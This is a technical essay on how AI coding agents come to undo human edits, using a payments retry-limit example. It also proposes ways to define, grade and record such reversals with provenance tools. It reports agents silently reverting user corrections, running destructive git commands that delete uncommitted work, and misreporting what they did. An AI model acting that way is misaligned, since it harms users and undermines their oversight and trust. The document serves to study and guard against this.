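# Tracking edit provenance so that AI agents can detect when they are reversing a human decision

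## How an agent comes to undo a person's edit

Programmers increasingly write software alongside AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to read files, edit them and run commands. Other people use agents in much the same way on reports and configuration files. The person and the agent take turns changing the same files, and occasionally the agent undoes something the person did. Usually nobody asked it to, and sometimes neither the person nor the agent notices.

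The model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes the person's request to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and sends back the results. Claude Code, Codex CLI and the code editor Cursor all contain a harness. Each requested action, such as opening a file or replacing a line, is a tool call. Everything the model can use at a given moment (the request, the earlier conversation, the files it has opened, the output of commands) has to fit into its context window, which holds a limited amount of text. The window contains copies of the files' contents, and these copies don't change when somebody edits the files on disk.

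Most software projects keep their history in Git, a version-control program. A commit is a snapshot of the project that Git stores with an author, a date and a short message. A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions. An uncommitted change is an edit in the working files that isn't in any commit yet. If something overwrites it, Git usually has no copy to restore.

### One constant in a payments file

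Suppose an agent writes a file that charges customers' cards and includes the line `MAX_RETRIES = 5`, which makes the program try a failing call to the card company up to five times (version A). A person reads the file and notices that a call can fail after the card company has already taken the money, for example because the confirmation got lost, and that a second try could then charge the customer twice. She changes the 5 to 1 so that the program tries only once (version B). The next day she asks the agent to log each payment. The agent returns a file with working logging, but `MAX_RETRIES` is 5 again (version C).

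C differs from B in both the logging she asked for and the retry limit, which she didn't ask to change, but it differs from A only in the logging. So as far as its own copy shows, an agent that started from A has done exactly what she requested and has nothing else to report.

### Six routes to version C

The simplest way an agent undoes a person's edit is by working from a stale copy. The agent wrote version A, which is still in its context window, so when asked to add logging it may build on that text without reopening the file. Some editing tools guard against this with a freshness check, which tests before writing whether the file has changed since the agent last read it. But an agent can undo an edit even after being told about it, because its context window then holds both the old text and the notice of the change, and it sometimes follows the old text. In the Cursor forum thread *Agent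 reverts my manual edits in between queries*, a user describes the payments case almost exactly: the agent writes some text, the user corrects it by hand, and the next request brings the old wording back. Cursor replied that this is a known issue. The harness already gives the agent a diff of the manual edits, with an instruction to leave the user's reversions alone, but "at the model level it's still a guideline, not a hard rule".

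An agent can edit a file by replacing specific lines or by rewriting the whole file. Rewriting is riskier because the model has to reproduce every line, including those unrelated to the task, and may change any of them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long simulated editing jobs in 52 professional domains. Even the strongest models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, had corrupted an average of 25% of document content after 20 interactions, and the errors were sparse, severe and silent. The 25% figure is a poor guide to how often an agent would undo a person's edit, because the experiment measured every kind of damage to text of any origin, and newer models have come out since. But the experiment does show that lines nobody mentioned can change during an edit.

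An old plan or instruction file can also bring the 5 back. Agents often write a plan before they write code, and many projects keep an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the harness loads at the start of every session. If either contains "retry five times" and the person corrects only the code, an agent that later regenerates the code from that file or plan will put the 5 back.

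Xu and Wu (2026) tested a similar situation in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated instruction file prescribed one convention while all the existing code followed another, then asked Claude Code and Codex CLI to add a feature. The new code matched the instruction file in 90.1% of the agents' choices. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote working code to fit the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

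Xu and Wu blame the way the two sources reach the model. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, whereas code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool, and developers train models to rank tool output lower so that text hidden in a file can't hijack the agent. Their projects contained no fresh human edits. Still, an edit made by hand reaches the model by that same lower-ranked channel, so the worry seems to carry over. (Editing the plan may not help either: a reply in another Cursor thread, *Annoying agent behavior*, complains that the agent ignores manual changes to a plan when it builds from it.)

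Clean-up commands can also undo a person's edit. `git restore` followed by a file's name replaces the working file with the last saved snapshot. If version A is committed and version B isn't, the command turns B back into A. When the agent then adds its logging to A, the diff against the last commit will show only the logging, so even a careful reviewer could miss the loss.

Users have reported coding agents discarding their edits. *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox* describes an agent that had been told not to commit certain files. The agent ran `git restore` on a bibliography and permanently deleted several new entries, which Cursor's reply confirmed from the screenshot. In *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, a user asked for a pull request (a proposed set of changes) containing only the interface work and lost other uncommitted work. In *Codex will overwrite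 any code changes it did not create*, a third user says that Codex CLI always restores any file that someone else touches while it is working, as "clean up", though nobody in that thread confirmed the pattern.

An agent can also lose track of a person's edit during a long session. When the context window fills up, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, often a summary written by a model. Harness makers call this compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that some harnesses use a fixed rule instead of a model to decide which entries to keep. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all carry the compacted text forward in place of the full history, and each later compaction works on the result of the one before. Later compactions therefore can't recover a detail that an earlier one dropped.

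Suppose the person had told the agent, "I set the retries to 1, don't touch that." Compaction often loses remarks like this. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) took 44 real coding sessions and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. Compaction lost 6.2% of the feature requirements but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. The paper's explanation is that an agent can infer what it was supposed to build from what it has built so far, while a prohibition leaves no such trace. In the payments case, the file would still set retries to 1, but the agent would have lost the reason for that value, which is the main thing that would stop it from following an old plan or "improving" the number.

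An agent can also undo a person's edit by deliberately fixing what looks like a mistake. It opens the current file, reads `MAX_RETRIES = 1`, thinks the value is wrong because a retry limit that allows no retries looks odd, and sets it to 5. A freshness check would pass because the agent's copy is up to date.

The closest measurements come from agents working after other agents. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had two agents, each with its own assignment, take turns on the same code. The second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs when the assignments conflicted, compared with 5% when they were complementary. Showing the agents the history of earlier edits raised overwriting from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The transcripts suggest this happened because agents compared the attributed edits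 with their own requirement, treated them as failed attempts and replaced them, whereas without the history they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. The results are evidence against assuming that an agent will leave a change alone if it can see who made it. Agents might well defer more to a person than to another agent, but these experiments can't settle that.

### Losses that no model chose

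Some edits vanish without any decision by the model. Cursor confirmed one such bug in *Agent code changes are automatically deleted*. When a file is open in both a normal editor tab and the Agent Review tab, the agent's own changes appear and then revert almost at once.

*Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* describes an incident from March 2026. In the middle of a long session, something stashed the uncommitted changes in 45 files and restored the last committed versions. According to the user's logs, the agent was only reading and searching files at the time. Cursor replied that an internal workspace operation appeared to have run the Git commands. The agent kept working from the old files, unaware of the change. A bug in the editor can therefore cause the stale-copy problem, in which the agent opens the file, finds version A on disk and reasonably builds on it.

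A harness's undo feature might also erase a person's edit. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent called OpenDev, whose undo feature takes a snapshot at every step in which the agent modifies files and later restores whole files from it. Restoring a file would presumably also remove any edit a person had made to it since the snapshot.

Training a model to respect human edits can't fix faults of this kind, so anyone counting reversals has to separate them from the ones the model causes. The two are hard for a user to tell apart. *Editor can lose/overwrite code during iterative edits* reported what looked like unstable file saving and asked Cursor to investigate its write operations. The reply attributed the problem to the agent, which can overwrite manual edits in later turns even when the new request is unrelated to them.

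### How often it happens

Users of more than one product have made this complaint. A user of Qoder, another AI code editor, reports in *Manual Code Edits Lost Between Agent Prompts* that on the second prompt the agent undoes whatever the user fixed by hand after the first. On Vercel's community forum, *When I manually edit the code then use the chatbot* reports that the chatbot often reverts manual edits before applying its own. In the "annoying agent behavior" thread, the agent reverts configuration values and file paths, much like the retry limit, and two other users say they have seen the same.

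These are anecdotes, and some are weaker than others. In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, the poster believes that Codex replaced local code with an old version from the repository, but had no backup and found nothing useful in the Git records. In *Claude reverts code for no reason*, the poster withdrew the complaint after noticing that the two snippets came from different parts of the program. Together with Cursor's admissions, the threads show that reversals happen. We can't estimate a rate from them, because people don't post when their edits survive or when they don't notice the loss.

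*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of real coding sessions that is the best starting point for numbers. The developers work in public GitHub repositories and have chosen to install a logging tool from Entire.io. The tool records each session's prompts, replies and tool calls, links them to the resulting commits, and attributes every committed line to the person or the agent. The April 2026 release held almost 6,000 sessions from about 200 repositories, with more than 63,000 prompts and 355,000 tool calls. By September the collection covered 707 repositories.

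Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that 59.0% of sessions in the released data contain repository changes attributed to the user. They report this analysis in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* as background for SWE-Touch, their test of how agents handle planted user edits. The figure agrees well with Baumann and colleagues' own breakdown for April, in which people wrote all the committed code in 22.7% of sessions and shared the writing with the agent in 36.5%, a total of 59.2%.

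That figure counts human edits, not reversals, and it doesn't show that the person and the agent touched the same lines. If it is based on committed lines, as the match suggests, it also misses the case at issue, because if the agent had changed the 1 back to a 5 before anyone committed the file, the person's edit would have left no line to attribute. Baumann and colleagues also warn that attribution can be wrong when a person and an agent change a file at the same time. Their sample consists of early adopters, and about 16% of sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

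The data do suggest that agents often have the opportunity to reverse a person's edit. In the April release, excluding sessions in which people wrote all the code, only 44.3% of the code that agents produced survived into commits, and people deleted most of the rest. Survival had risen to 59.4% by September. People frequently rework what agents write, often while the session is still open and the earlier version is still in the agent's context window.

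### Why silence matters

A human edit is often a correction. The person in the payments example found a fault and fixed it, and she has no reason to look at that line again. She can object within seconds if the agent tells her that it has raised the limit to 5. Otherwise she will believe her correction still stands, and may first learn that it is gone from a customer who has paid twice. In Xu and Wu's runs with the outdated instruction file, Claude Code pointed out the conflict with the existing code in 79 of 80 final replies, while Codex CLI did so in 2 of 80. People also can't always rely on an agent's account of its own work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back against the agent. The agent had misreported what it had done in 22.58%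 of those episodes. The count includes only problems that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat, so it leaves out reversals that nobody caught.

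## Define which changes count as reversing a human decision

To count reversals, including those nobody complains about, a grader (a person or program that scores an agent's actions) needs a rule that works without asking whoever made the edit. Wikipedia has had such a rule for years because it limits how often editors may undo each other's work. Its help page *Help:Reverting* defines a revert by its "practical effect", so an edit counts if it returns some or all of a page to an earlier version, however it was made.

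The same approach works for agents. An agent reverses a human edit if its change removes some or all of what the edit did, and that effect is still missing when the agent hands the work back. The agent's motive and method don't matter at this stage. An agent that briefly sets the retry limit to 5 for a test, then restores it to 1, hasn't reversed the human's edit.

### Five kinds of reversal

| Kind | The person's edit | The agent's version |
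|---|---|---|
| Exact reversal | Changes `MAX_RETRIES` from 5 to 1 | Sets it to 5 |
| Partial reversal | Changes the limit from 5 to 1 for both charges and refunds | Leaves charges at 1 but sets refunds to 5 |
| Replacement by a third value | Changes `MAX_RETRIES` from 5 to 1 | Sets it to 3 |
| Reinsertion | Deletes a function that resends a charge after a timeout | Writes the function again, perhaps under a new name |
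| Behavioural reversal | Changes `MAX_RETRIES` from 5 to 1 | Leaves the 1 but puts the payment call in a loop that runs five times |

Version C of the payments file exactly reverses the person's edit, but the agent also added logging, so the file as a whole matches no earlier version. Wikimedia's research page *Research:Revert* calls this a "full revert plus changes". It reports one estimate that comparing whole pages finds 94% of Wikipedia's reverts, and later work that found 12% more by comparing the text in detail. Whole-file comparison would probably find a much smaller share of agents' reversals, because agents have usually been asked for new work, which also changes the file. The rule therefore has to apply to each human edit separately.

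Whether changing the setting to a third value counts as a reversal depends on why the person made her edit. She chose a limit of 1 to prevent a second charge, and a limit of 3 allows one, so it undoes her edit. If she had only wanted fewer attempts, a limit of 3 would preserve part of her change. A tool without access to her reason can flag the new value but can't determine whether it reverses her decision.

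Reinserting code that a person deleted is easy to overlook, but agents have many opportunities to do it. In the September SWE-chat sessions where agents wrote some of the committed code, Baumann and colleagues found that people deleted 29.8% of what the agents produced and directly overwrote far less. A deleted function leaves no line in the current file, so an agent reading that file can't tell that someone removed it deliberately.

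A behavioural reversal leaves the person's line untouched. Running the program against a simulated card company that always fails, and counting the calls, will reveal the reversal, but comparing the line with its earlier versions won't. That comparison can also report a reversal that didn't happen. If the agent moves the limit into a settings file and keeps it at 1, the person's line disappears but her edit still holds.

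### What a mechanical count got wrong on Wikipedia

Researchers have counted reverts on Wikipedia since at least 2007. Two studies of Wikipedia bots, programs that make routine edits from their own accounts, reached very different conclusions about what the counts mean.

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years. They computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for every version of every article and recorded a revert whenever an earlier hash reappeared. They excluded self-reverts and reverts between bots and their owners. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. Bots were also more likely to revert each other back, which happened in 46% of bot pairs and 9% of human pairs. They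 concluded that even bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement".

Much of the gap in the raw count arises because bots edit so much. The same English data contain about 2 bot-bot reverts per thousand bot edits, compared with 79 human-human reverts per thousand human edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that the higher count doesn't mean bots conflict more than people do. They traced most of the conflict to bots that maintained links between language editions.

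Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, built a new dataset of seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They found 924,945 bot-bot reverts, 561,936 of them in articles. The median article revert came 62 days after the edit it undid, a long delay if the bots were fighting, and 93.9% of article reverts drew no revert in return on the same article. The 46% above comes from a different measure. The earlier study counted pairs of bots across all articles, so two bots that had each undone the other once, on unrelated pages, would count as reverting each other back.

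One of their cases concerns the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in its title, and a bot called Xqbot updated a page that forwarded readers to the old title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot updated the forwarding page again. This restored the page's earlier text exactly, so a hash comparison records one bot reverting another. Both bots ran the same code for the same purpose, and each was following a person's decision.

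Geiger and Halfaker sorted the remaining reverts by their edit summaries, the short notes that editors attach to changes, and checked samples by hand. Forwarding pages and language links accounted for 95.8% of the article reverts. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5%, and at most 4%, were real conflicts between bots.

Those percentages don't apply to coding agents, because nobody approves their tasks one by one as Wikipedia does for its bots. The method would still have the same weakness with coding agents, since matching text shows that an earlier state has come back but not whether anyone had decided against that state. Both studies also matched only whole pages, so they missed partial reverts.

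### Telling a decision from a mere change

Code also has routine churn. *Source Code Hotspots* (Muzammil, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) examines the most frequently changed lines in 91 GitHub projects. Automated accounts made 74% of the commits analysed, although a single bot made about half of the total. One common pattern was "Formatting Ping-Pong", in which a line switches back and forth between layouts. Bots made 46% of those commits, and the rest were under people's names. Some of the rest probably came from formatters, programs that tidy the layout of code, running on people's own computers. A human name on a change therefore doesn't prove that a person chose it. If running the project's formatter on both versions makes them identical, an agent that restores the old layout hasn't reversed a decision.

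An accidental save isn't a decision, but a program can rarely tell for certain that a save was accidental. For example, `MAX_RETRIES = 1` could be a typo for 10. An agent that suspects a mistake should ask about it, or at least mention it, rather than silently fix it.

Accepted AI suggestions are ambiguous because a person may have read them closely or hardly at all. Baumann and colleagues found that people committed 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all the committed code, and 55.9% where the person and the agent shared the writing. The data can't show whether the higher rate came from better code or looser checking. Acceptance alone is weak evidence of a human decision, so it seems reasonable to treat a suggested line as the agent's until the person edits it or refers to it. But when a person gives an explicit instruction, such as "set the retries to 1", the decision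 is theirs even if the agent types the change.

The comparison should always use the person's latest decision, so an edit stops counting once she withdraws it. Suppose she changes a limit from 5 to 1, then changes it back to 5. An agent that later restores the 1 from an old copy is reversing her decision, while an agent that writes 5 is following it.

Two people can also disagree. Suppose the head of payments sets the limit to 1 and a new colleague asks the agent to change it to 5. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. But the levels separate OpenAI, the developers who build on its models and the users, so they don't rank two colleagues working on the same file. A project would need its own ranking, such as a list of who must approve changes to which files. Without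 one, the agent should point out the earlier edit to the colleague before changing the limit.

### Evidence that an edit was deliberate

It makes more sense to presume that an edit is deliberate than to require proof of intent, provided that a person made it by hand or asked for it, it changes more than layout, and she hasn't withdrawn it. Most edits come with no explanation, and if the person hasn't committed her change from 5 to 1, it doesn't even have a commit message. Requiring proof would leave that change unprotected. Asking her a needless question about a typo does far less harm than losing a correction.

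Further evidence can raise confidence. A repeated correction is probably the strongest, because if the agent restores the 5 and she changes it to 1 again, a typo is no longer plausible. A comment beside the line, such as "a second try can charge the customer twice", is nearly as strong and also gives the reason. The conversation may also help. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back against the agent in 45.7% of turns, often with corrections or failure reports, so a complaint about double charges might well come just before the edit.

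Commit messages are less dependable. *ComBeautify* (2026) observes that developers use them mainly to express the intent behind a change but often lack the motivation to write them properly. It cites a message from the Apache web server project that begins "Greg was right, I was wrong" as a poor example, because it describes the team and not the change. But the message is excellent evidence of a deliberate edit, because it shows that somebody argued about the code and then changed their mind.

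A message can also be false. Geiger and Halfaker describe a Wikipedia bot, CyberBot II, that was supposed to repair references with dead links. A bug made it delete parts of the references instead, but it kept labeling these edits as source rescues in its edit summaries. A message is evidence of its author's intent, but you need the diff to see what the change did.

### Four outcomes for a test

Suppose we test an agent by changing the limit from 5 to 1 and then asking it to add logging. If the logging works and the limit is still 1, the outcome is "edit kept". If the agent raises the limit and tells the person that it did and why, the outcome is a disclosed override. If it raises the limit without being asked and doesn't mention it, the outcome is a silent reversal.

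Illustrating the fourth outcome, "edit kept although it breaks the task", takes a different request. Suppose the person asks the agent to make the program recover from brief network failures, which requires a second attempt. If the agent leaves the limit at 1 to preserve her edit, the program it hands back still stops after one failure, so it hasn't done what she asked.

This happens often when the edit is wrong. In SWE-Touch, Tan and colleagues planted user edits that conflicted with the task, so that even the known correct fix failed the tests when combined with the planted edit. Among runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without the edit, 63.3% ended with the user's conflicting code still active. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with something incorrect.

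A grader that checked only whether the edit survived would give full marks to that 63.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card describes a similar training reward, which gave the model positive reinforcement if it didn't revert a simulated user's conflicting changes. That reward suits OpenAI's purpose of preventing data loss, but a test also needs to measure whether the agent completes the task.

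The definition also needs a standard for disclosure. Tan and colleagues classify an agent's response as counteracting the edit, following it or making no commitment, but these categories don't show whether the agent told the user. Neither a diff containing the change nor a vague summary such as "updated payment settings" should count as disclosure. The reply should name the retry limit, give the old and new values and explain the change. If an agent keeps the edit and explains why the task is unfinished, the outcome is still "edit kept although it breaks the task", but the grader should record the explanation because it lets the person decide whether to keep the edit.

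### When overriding is right

The clearest case is a later instruction from the same person. If she writes "let it try three times after all", her earlier edit no longer stands and the test should expect a 3. Vaguer requests are harder to judge. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, summarises the rule for instructions of equal authority. Explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, later ones take priority over earlier ones. If she asks the agent to "make payments more reliable", that might imply more retries, but her change to 1 was explicit, so by this rule the agent should look for another way to improve reliability, or ask.

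A question isn't an instruction. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives its grader rules for deciding whether an agent had permission to act, under which "Why is this slow?" asks for a diagnosis and doesn't authorise a rewrite, even of code the agent wrote itself. By the same rule, "why is this only 1?" wouldn't authorise changing the value to 5. The grader must also check all of the user's messages for a standing mandate, since permission given an hour earlier may still cover what the agent did.

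An agent may also be right to undo an edit that nobody has withdrawn, such as one that publishes a password by mistake. Wikipedia's edit warring policy exempts some reverts from its limits, including those that remove obvious vandalism or clear copyright violations, but it requires anyone who claims an exemption to explain it visibly. Agents could do the same. If the person who made the edit is available, the agent should ask her first. If she isn't, it could override an edit that she can easily restore and tell her what it did. But if changing her retry limit of 1 might charge customers twice before she reads the message, the agent should leave the limit in place and explain what it couldn't finish.

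## Record who made each change, and why

A tool can warn that an agent is about to reverse a human edit only if it has a record of that edit. Most software projects rely on Git for their history, but Git misses many of the edits that matter here.

### What `git blame` can't show

`git blame` prints a file and shows beside each line the last commit that changed it, with that commit's author and date. If the person in the payments example commits `MAX_RETRIES = 1` herself, her name appears next to that line.

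But an agent working on her computer normally uses her Git settings, so it commits under her name too. *Agent Blame* (Varadarajan, 2026) points out that `git blame` shows who committed a line but not whether a person or an agent wrote it. Her one correction therefore looks the same as all the lines the agent wrote, which she may never have read.

Git records even less about uncommitted edits. `git blame` labels them "Not Committed Yet" and shows no author. If the agent restores the 5 before anyone commits the file, Git never records her change to 1.

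Committing after every change would avoid this, but people find it tedious. For *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers about programming with AI assistants. One had tried to commit each change the model made, but found it "annoying" and often forgot. Another complained that uncommitted code got mixed in with new AI code and was hard to separate.

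Even a committed edit can drop out of the main history. Many teams squash a branch (combine its commits into one) before adding it to the main version. If the branch's commits set the limit to 5, then 1, then 5 again, the combined commit contains only the last value.

`git blame` annotates only the lines still in a file, so it doesn't show deletions. Git's older snapshots still contain the deleted text, and `git log -S` can find the commits that added or removed a given string, but only if you know what to search for. An agent about to write a function that resends charges has no reason to look for one that somebody removed last week. The SWE-chat data showed that people delete agents' code far more often than they overwrite it, so a record built only from the remaining lines would miss the most common kind of correction. Each deletion needs its own entry that identifies the missing text,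 where it was and who removed it.

### How Git AI separates a person's lines from an agent's

Git AI is a free, open-source extension to Git that records which agent session wrote each line. According to an undated banner on its website, the project is now part of OpenAI. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), an entry in a technology news digest, carried the headline that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders on 13 September 2026.

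Git AI uses hooks, which are commands that a harness runs automatically at set moments. One hook runs just before the agent's tool call changes a file, and another runs just after. Each hook creates a checkpoint, which records what has changed since the previous checkpoint and stays on the person's computer. According to Git AI's version 1.0 announcement, the checkpoint before the tool call credits every change since the last one to a human, and the checkpoint after it credits the new changes to the agent.

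In the payments example, suppose the first session writes a 40-line file with the retry limit on line 12. A second session adds six lines of logging at the end but also changes the retry limit back to 5.

| Checkpoint | Change since the previous checkpoint | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| After the first session's write | Lines 1–40 appear, including `MAX_RETRIES = 5` | `session_1` |
| Before the second session's write | Line 12 goes from 5 to 1 | Human |
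| After the second session's write | Lines 41–46 appear and line 12 goes from 1 to 5 | `session_2` |

At this point the record contains everything needed to spot the reversal. When somebody commits the file, Git AI condenses the checkpoints into an authorship log and attaches it to the commit as a git note, which is text that Git stores alongside a commit without altering it. The log lists line numbers under each agent session, followed by details such as the model, the human author and a link to the conversation. If the agent had left the limit alone, the list of lines would be:

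```
payments.py
  session_1 1-11,13-40
  session_2 41-46
```

Line 12 appears under neither session, so by elimination it is the person's. tracevault_core's *gitai.rs*, part of a separate program that reads these notes, also treats the listed ranges as AI-written and has no field for human ones. With the 5 restored, the list should instead be:

```
payments.py
  session_1 1-11,13-40
  session_2 12,41-46
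```

This log correctly attributes line 12 to the second session, but it doesn't show that a person had set the limit to 1. Git AI keeps the checkpoints only until the commit, so a tool that uses them to detect the reversal has to read them before then. If the person commits version B before asking for the logging, line 12 counts as hers in that commit's log, and the evidence remains after the commit.

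To annotate a whole file, `git-ai blame` runs `git blame` to find each line's original commit and line number. It then looks up that line in the commit's authorship log and prints the agent's name if the log lists the line under a session.

Git identifies each note by its commit, and several everyday commands replace commits with new ones. Git AI has to move the attribution across:

- A rebase replays a branch's commits on top of a newer version of the project. In version 1.0, Git AI saved the attributions from the old branch, went through the new commits in order, matched their text to the saved attributions and wrote a new log for each.
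- For a squash, it merges the logs of the original commits into one.
- `git stash` sets uncommitted changes aside so that the person can bring them back later. Git AI moves the attributions along with the working files.

The new notes typically appear within 5 to 100 milliseconds of the command finishing. None of this restores an edit missing from the final text. If a squash drops the 1, the log for the 1 no longer corresponds to any line.

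Git AI partly supports tracking deletions. Version 1.0 logs listed the lines each prompt added and removed, but the sample logs in the current documentation list only existing lines. Git AI's stated capabilities include counting deleted lines per session and recording "which lines a human overrode". These features track what happens to an agent's code, but the documented log format has no entry for a function that a person deletes by hand.

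### Agent Trace, Agent Blame and agentdiff

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) specifies a common format in which different products can record who wrote what. Each record names a version of the project, files and ranges of lines, and labels each range human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also include a hash of the text, so that a tool can recognise the same lines after they move. The specification defines a contribution as an "addition, modification, or deletion", but a range has to point to lines in the recorded version, so it can't identify deleted lines. Cursor leaves storage and the handling of rebases to whoever implements the format.

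Agent Blame, made by the company Mesa, hashes each line that an agent adds and keeps the hashes on the user's computer. When somebody commits, the tool hashes the added lines and looks for matches. An exact match gets a confidence of 1.0, and one that matches only when spaces are ignored gets 0.95. Agent Blame stores the matches in git notes and treats unmatched lines as human or unknown. According to Varadarajan, the designers would rather miss some AI code than label a person's work as AI, so an agent's line that somebody has heavily reworked counts as human. Agent Blame doesn't record deletions.

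agentdiff logs each agent edit through hooks, matches the log to the commit and saves a record in the Agent Trace format. It can sign the record cryptographically so that later tampering is detectable. It also has a command, `agentdiff context`, that an agent can run before it edits a file. For each earlier agent edit, the command prints the lines concerned, the start of the user's prompt, the files the agent had read and a short statement of intent.

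In the payments case, running `agentdiff context payments.py` before an edit would give the agent the request and intent behind the original 5, but little about the human's later change. In agentdiff's sample output, a human change appears only as a file name, with no line numbers and no prompt. An agent that read this might well conclude that 5 was the intended value.

| Format or tool | Finest unit | Where the record is | What remains of a person's deletion |
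|---|---|---|---|
| Git AI | A line, linked to one tool call | Git notes, or a hosted store | A checkpoint until the next commit, then no documented entry |
| Agent Trace | A range of lines | Up to each tool | No lines for a record to point to |
| Agent Blame | A line that an agent added | Git notes | Nothing |
| agentdiff | A range of lines | A separate area of the Git repository | At most a file name marked "human" |

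The last column has gaps because these tools were built to mark AI code, not to protect human edits. Git AI is marketed as a way to measure the return on coding agents, Agent Blame reports the percentage of AI-written code, and agentdiff can fail a proposed change if AI wrote more than a set share of it. For those purposes, "human" can mean any code not marked as AI. Protecting human edits requires an explicit record of each thing a person changed or removed.

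### A vocabulary that includes deletion

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general standard for provenance. Five of PROV's terms cover what the formats above leave out, although it wasn't designed for coding agents.

| PROV term | Meaning | In the payments file |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A thing whose history you want to record | One version of the retry line |
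| Activity | Something that happens over time and uses, creates or ends entities | The person's edit |
| Agent | Whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity | The person, or the coding agent |
| Revision | A link from a new version to the one it came from | From `MAX_RETRIES = 1` back to `MAX_RETRIES = 5` |
| Invalidation | An activity bringing an entity to an end | The person deleting the function that resends charges |

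In PROV an "agent" can be a person, an organisation or a program, which is broader than the sense used elsewhere here.

The revision link preserves the old value, so a record of her edit contains both the 5 and the 1. Invalidation gives a deletion its own entry even though no line survives. For the deleted function, a record could look like this:

```
entity:          function resend_charge in payments.py
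last version:    commit 3f7a2b1, lines 52-67
invalidated by:  edit on 4 March, 10:42
agent:           the person (typed in the editor)
reason:          a timeout can follow a successful charge
```

If the deleted function was never committed, the record needs a copy of its text because there's no commit to point to. A hash takes less space but would only recognise an exact copy, and an agent may write the function again in different words. Some collaborative editors handle a similar problem by leaving a hidden marker, called a tombstone, where text used to be. If the deleted text included a password, the copy would include it too, so the tool should remove secrets before saving.

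### Recording the reason

The reason is the hardest field in that record to fill, because a diff shows that the limit went from 5 to 1 but not why.

The cheapest place to write a reason is a trailer, a `Name: value` line at the end of a commit message that programs can extract. *using git notes for ai context*, a guide for agents, uses trailers called Constraint, Directive and Rejected. For the retry limit, the message might be:

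```
Try each charge only once

Constraint: a second try can charge the customer twice
Rejected: any MAX_RETRIES above 1
```

Before editing `payments.py`, the agent runs a `git log` command that prints these trailers for every commit that touched the file. The trailers apply to a whole commit, so if the commit also changed other settings, the agent has to work out which line each trailer concerns. Somebody also has to write the trailers, and developers often don't bother to write good commit messages. An agent could help by noticing the uncommitted change, asking for the reason and drafting the trailer.

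*Documenting AI-generated code commits* (Spinellis, 2026) proposes trailers that record the AI tool, the model, a summary of the task and the prompts. They would go in every commit where AI played a role, so an edit made entirely by hand wouldn't get any. They would still preserve a decision that a person gave as an instruction, such as "set the retries to 1". All four formats above would credit that decision to AI because the agent typed the line.

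Git AI deals with this by linking lines to conversations. con/serve's *Git AI*, a comparison of such tools, notes that line attribution shows who wrote a line but a transcript is needed to show why it changed. Git AI's `/ask` command lets an agent look up the conversation behind a piece of code. In an example from Git AI's *git-ai* documentation, a developer asks why the code doesn't use a standard error-reporting library. The transcript shows that the code's author, Aidan, had told the agent not to delay the program's exit to send usage data. An agent that read only the code could describe the design but not the reason for it. `/ask` could explain the original 5 but probably not the person's change to 1, because a hand edit has no conversation behind it.

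EvoGraph, the tool that Exarhakos and colleagues built after their interviews, also connects conversations to code. It saves prompts and code states as points on a branching graph, and developers can return to any point, compare several or merge them. Twenty people each did one programming task with EvoGraph and one with an ordinary AI assistant, in varying order. They reported that EvoGraph was better for exploring alternatives, managing prompts and tracking AI changes, and that it lowered their mental load. These results are self-reported, and the study looked at people reading the history, not agents.

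Another approach is to capture the reason before the edit happens. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, presents Reactant, a system for writing documents with agents. The author types a request into the text at the place it concerns, such as `<@edit: shorten>`, and can put double angle brackets around words that must stay exactly as they are. Reactant then handles each request as a separate transaction:

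1. It compares the document with the last version it recorded. If they differ, something other than Reactant changed the text, and it saves the difference as an "unbound interval".
2. The agent carries out the request on a copy of the files.
3. The agent submits a list of what it added, deleted and transformed, with exact positions in the old and new text.
4. Reactant checks that these changes, applied to the old version, really produce the new one. If they do, it saves the request, both versions and the list together.

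The list includes deletions, so a record of them is kept. It also contains information that can't be recovered by comparing the two versions. If "recieved" becomes "received", the agent may have corrected the word or deleted it and written a new one, and the two versions would look the same in either case. Reactant can check that the agent's list fits the text, but it relies on the agent to report which of the two happened.

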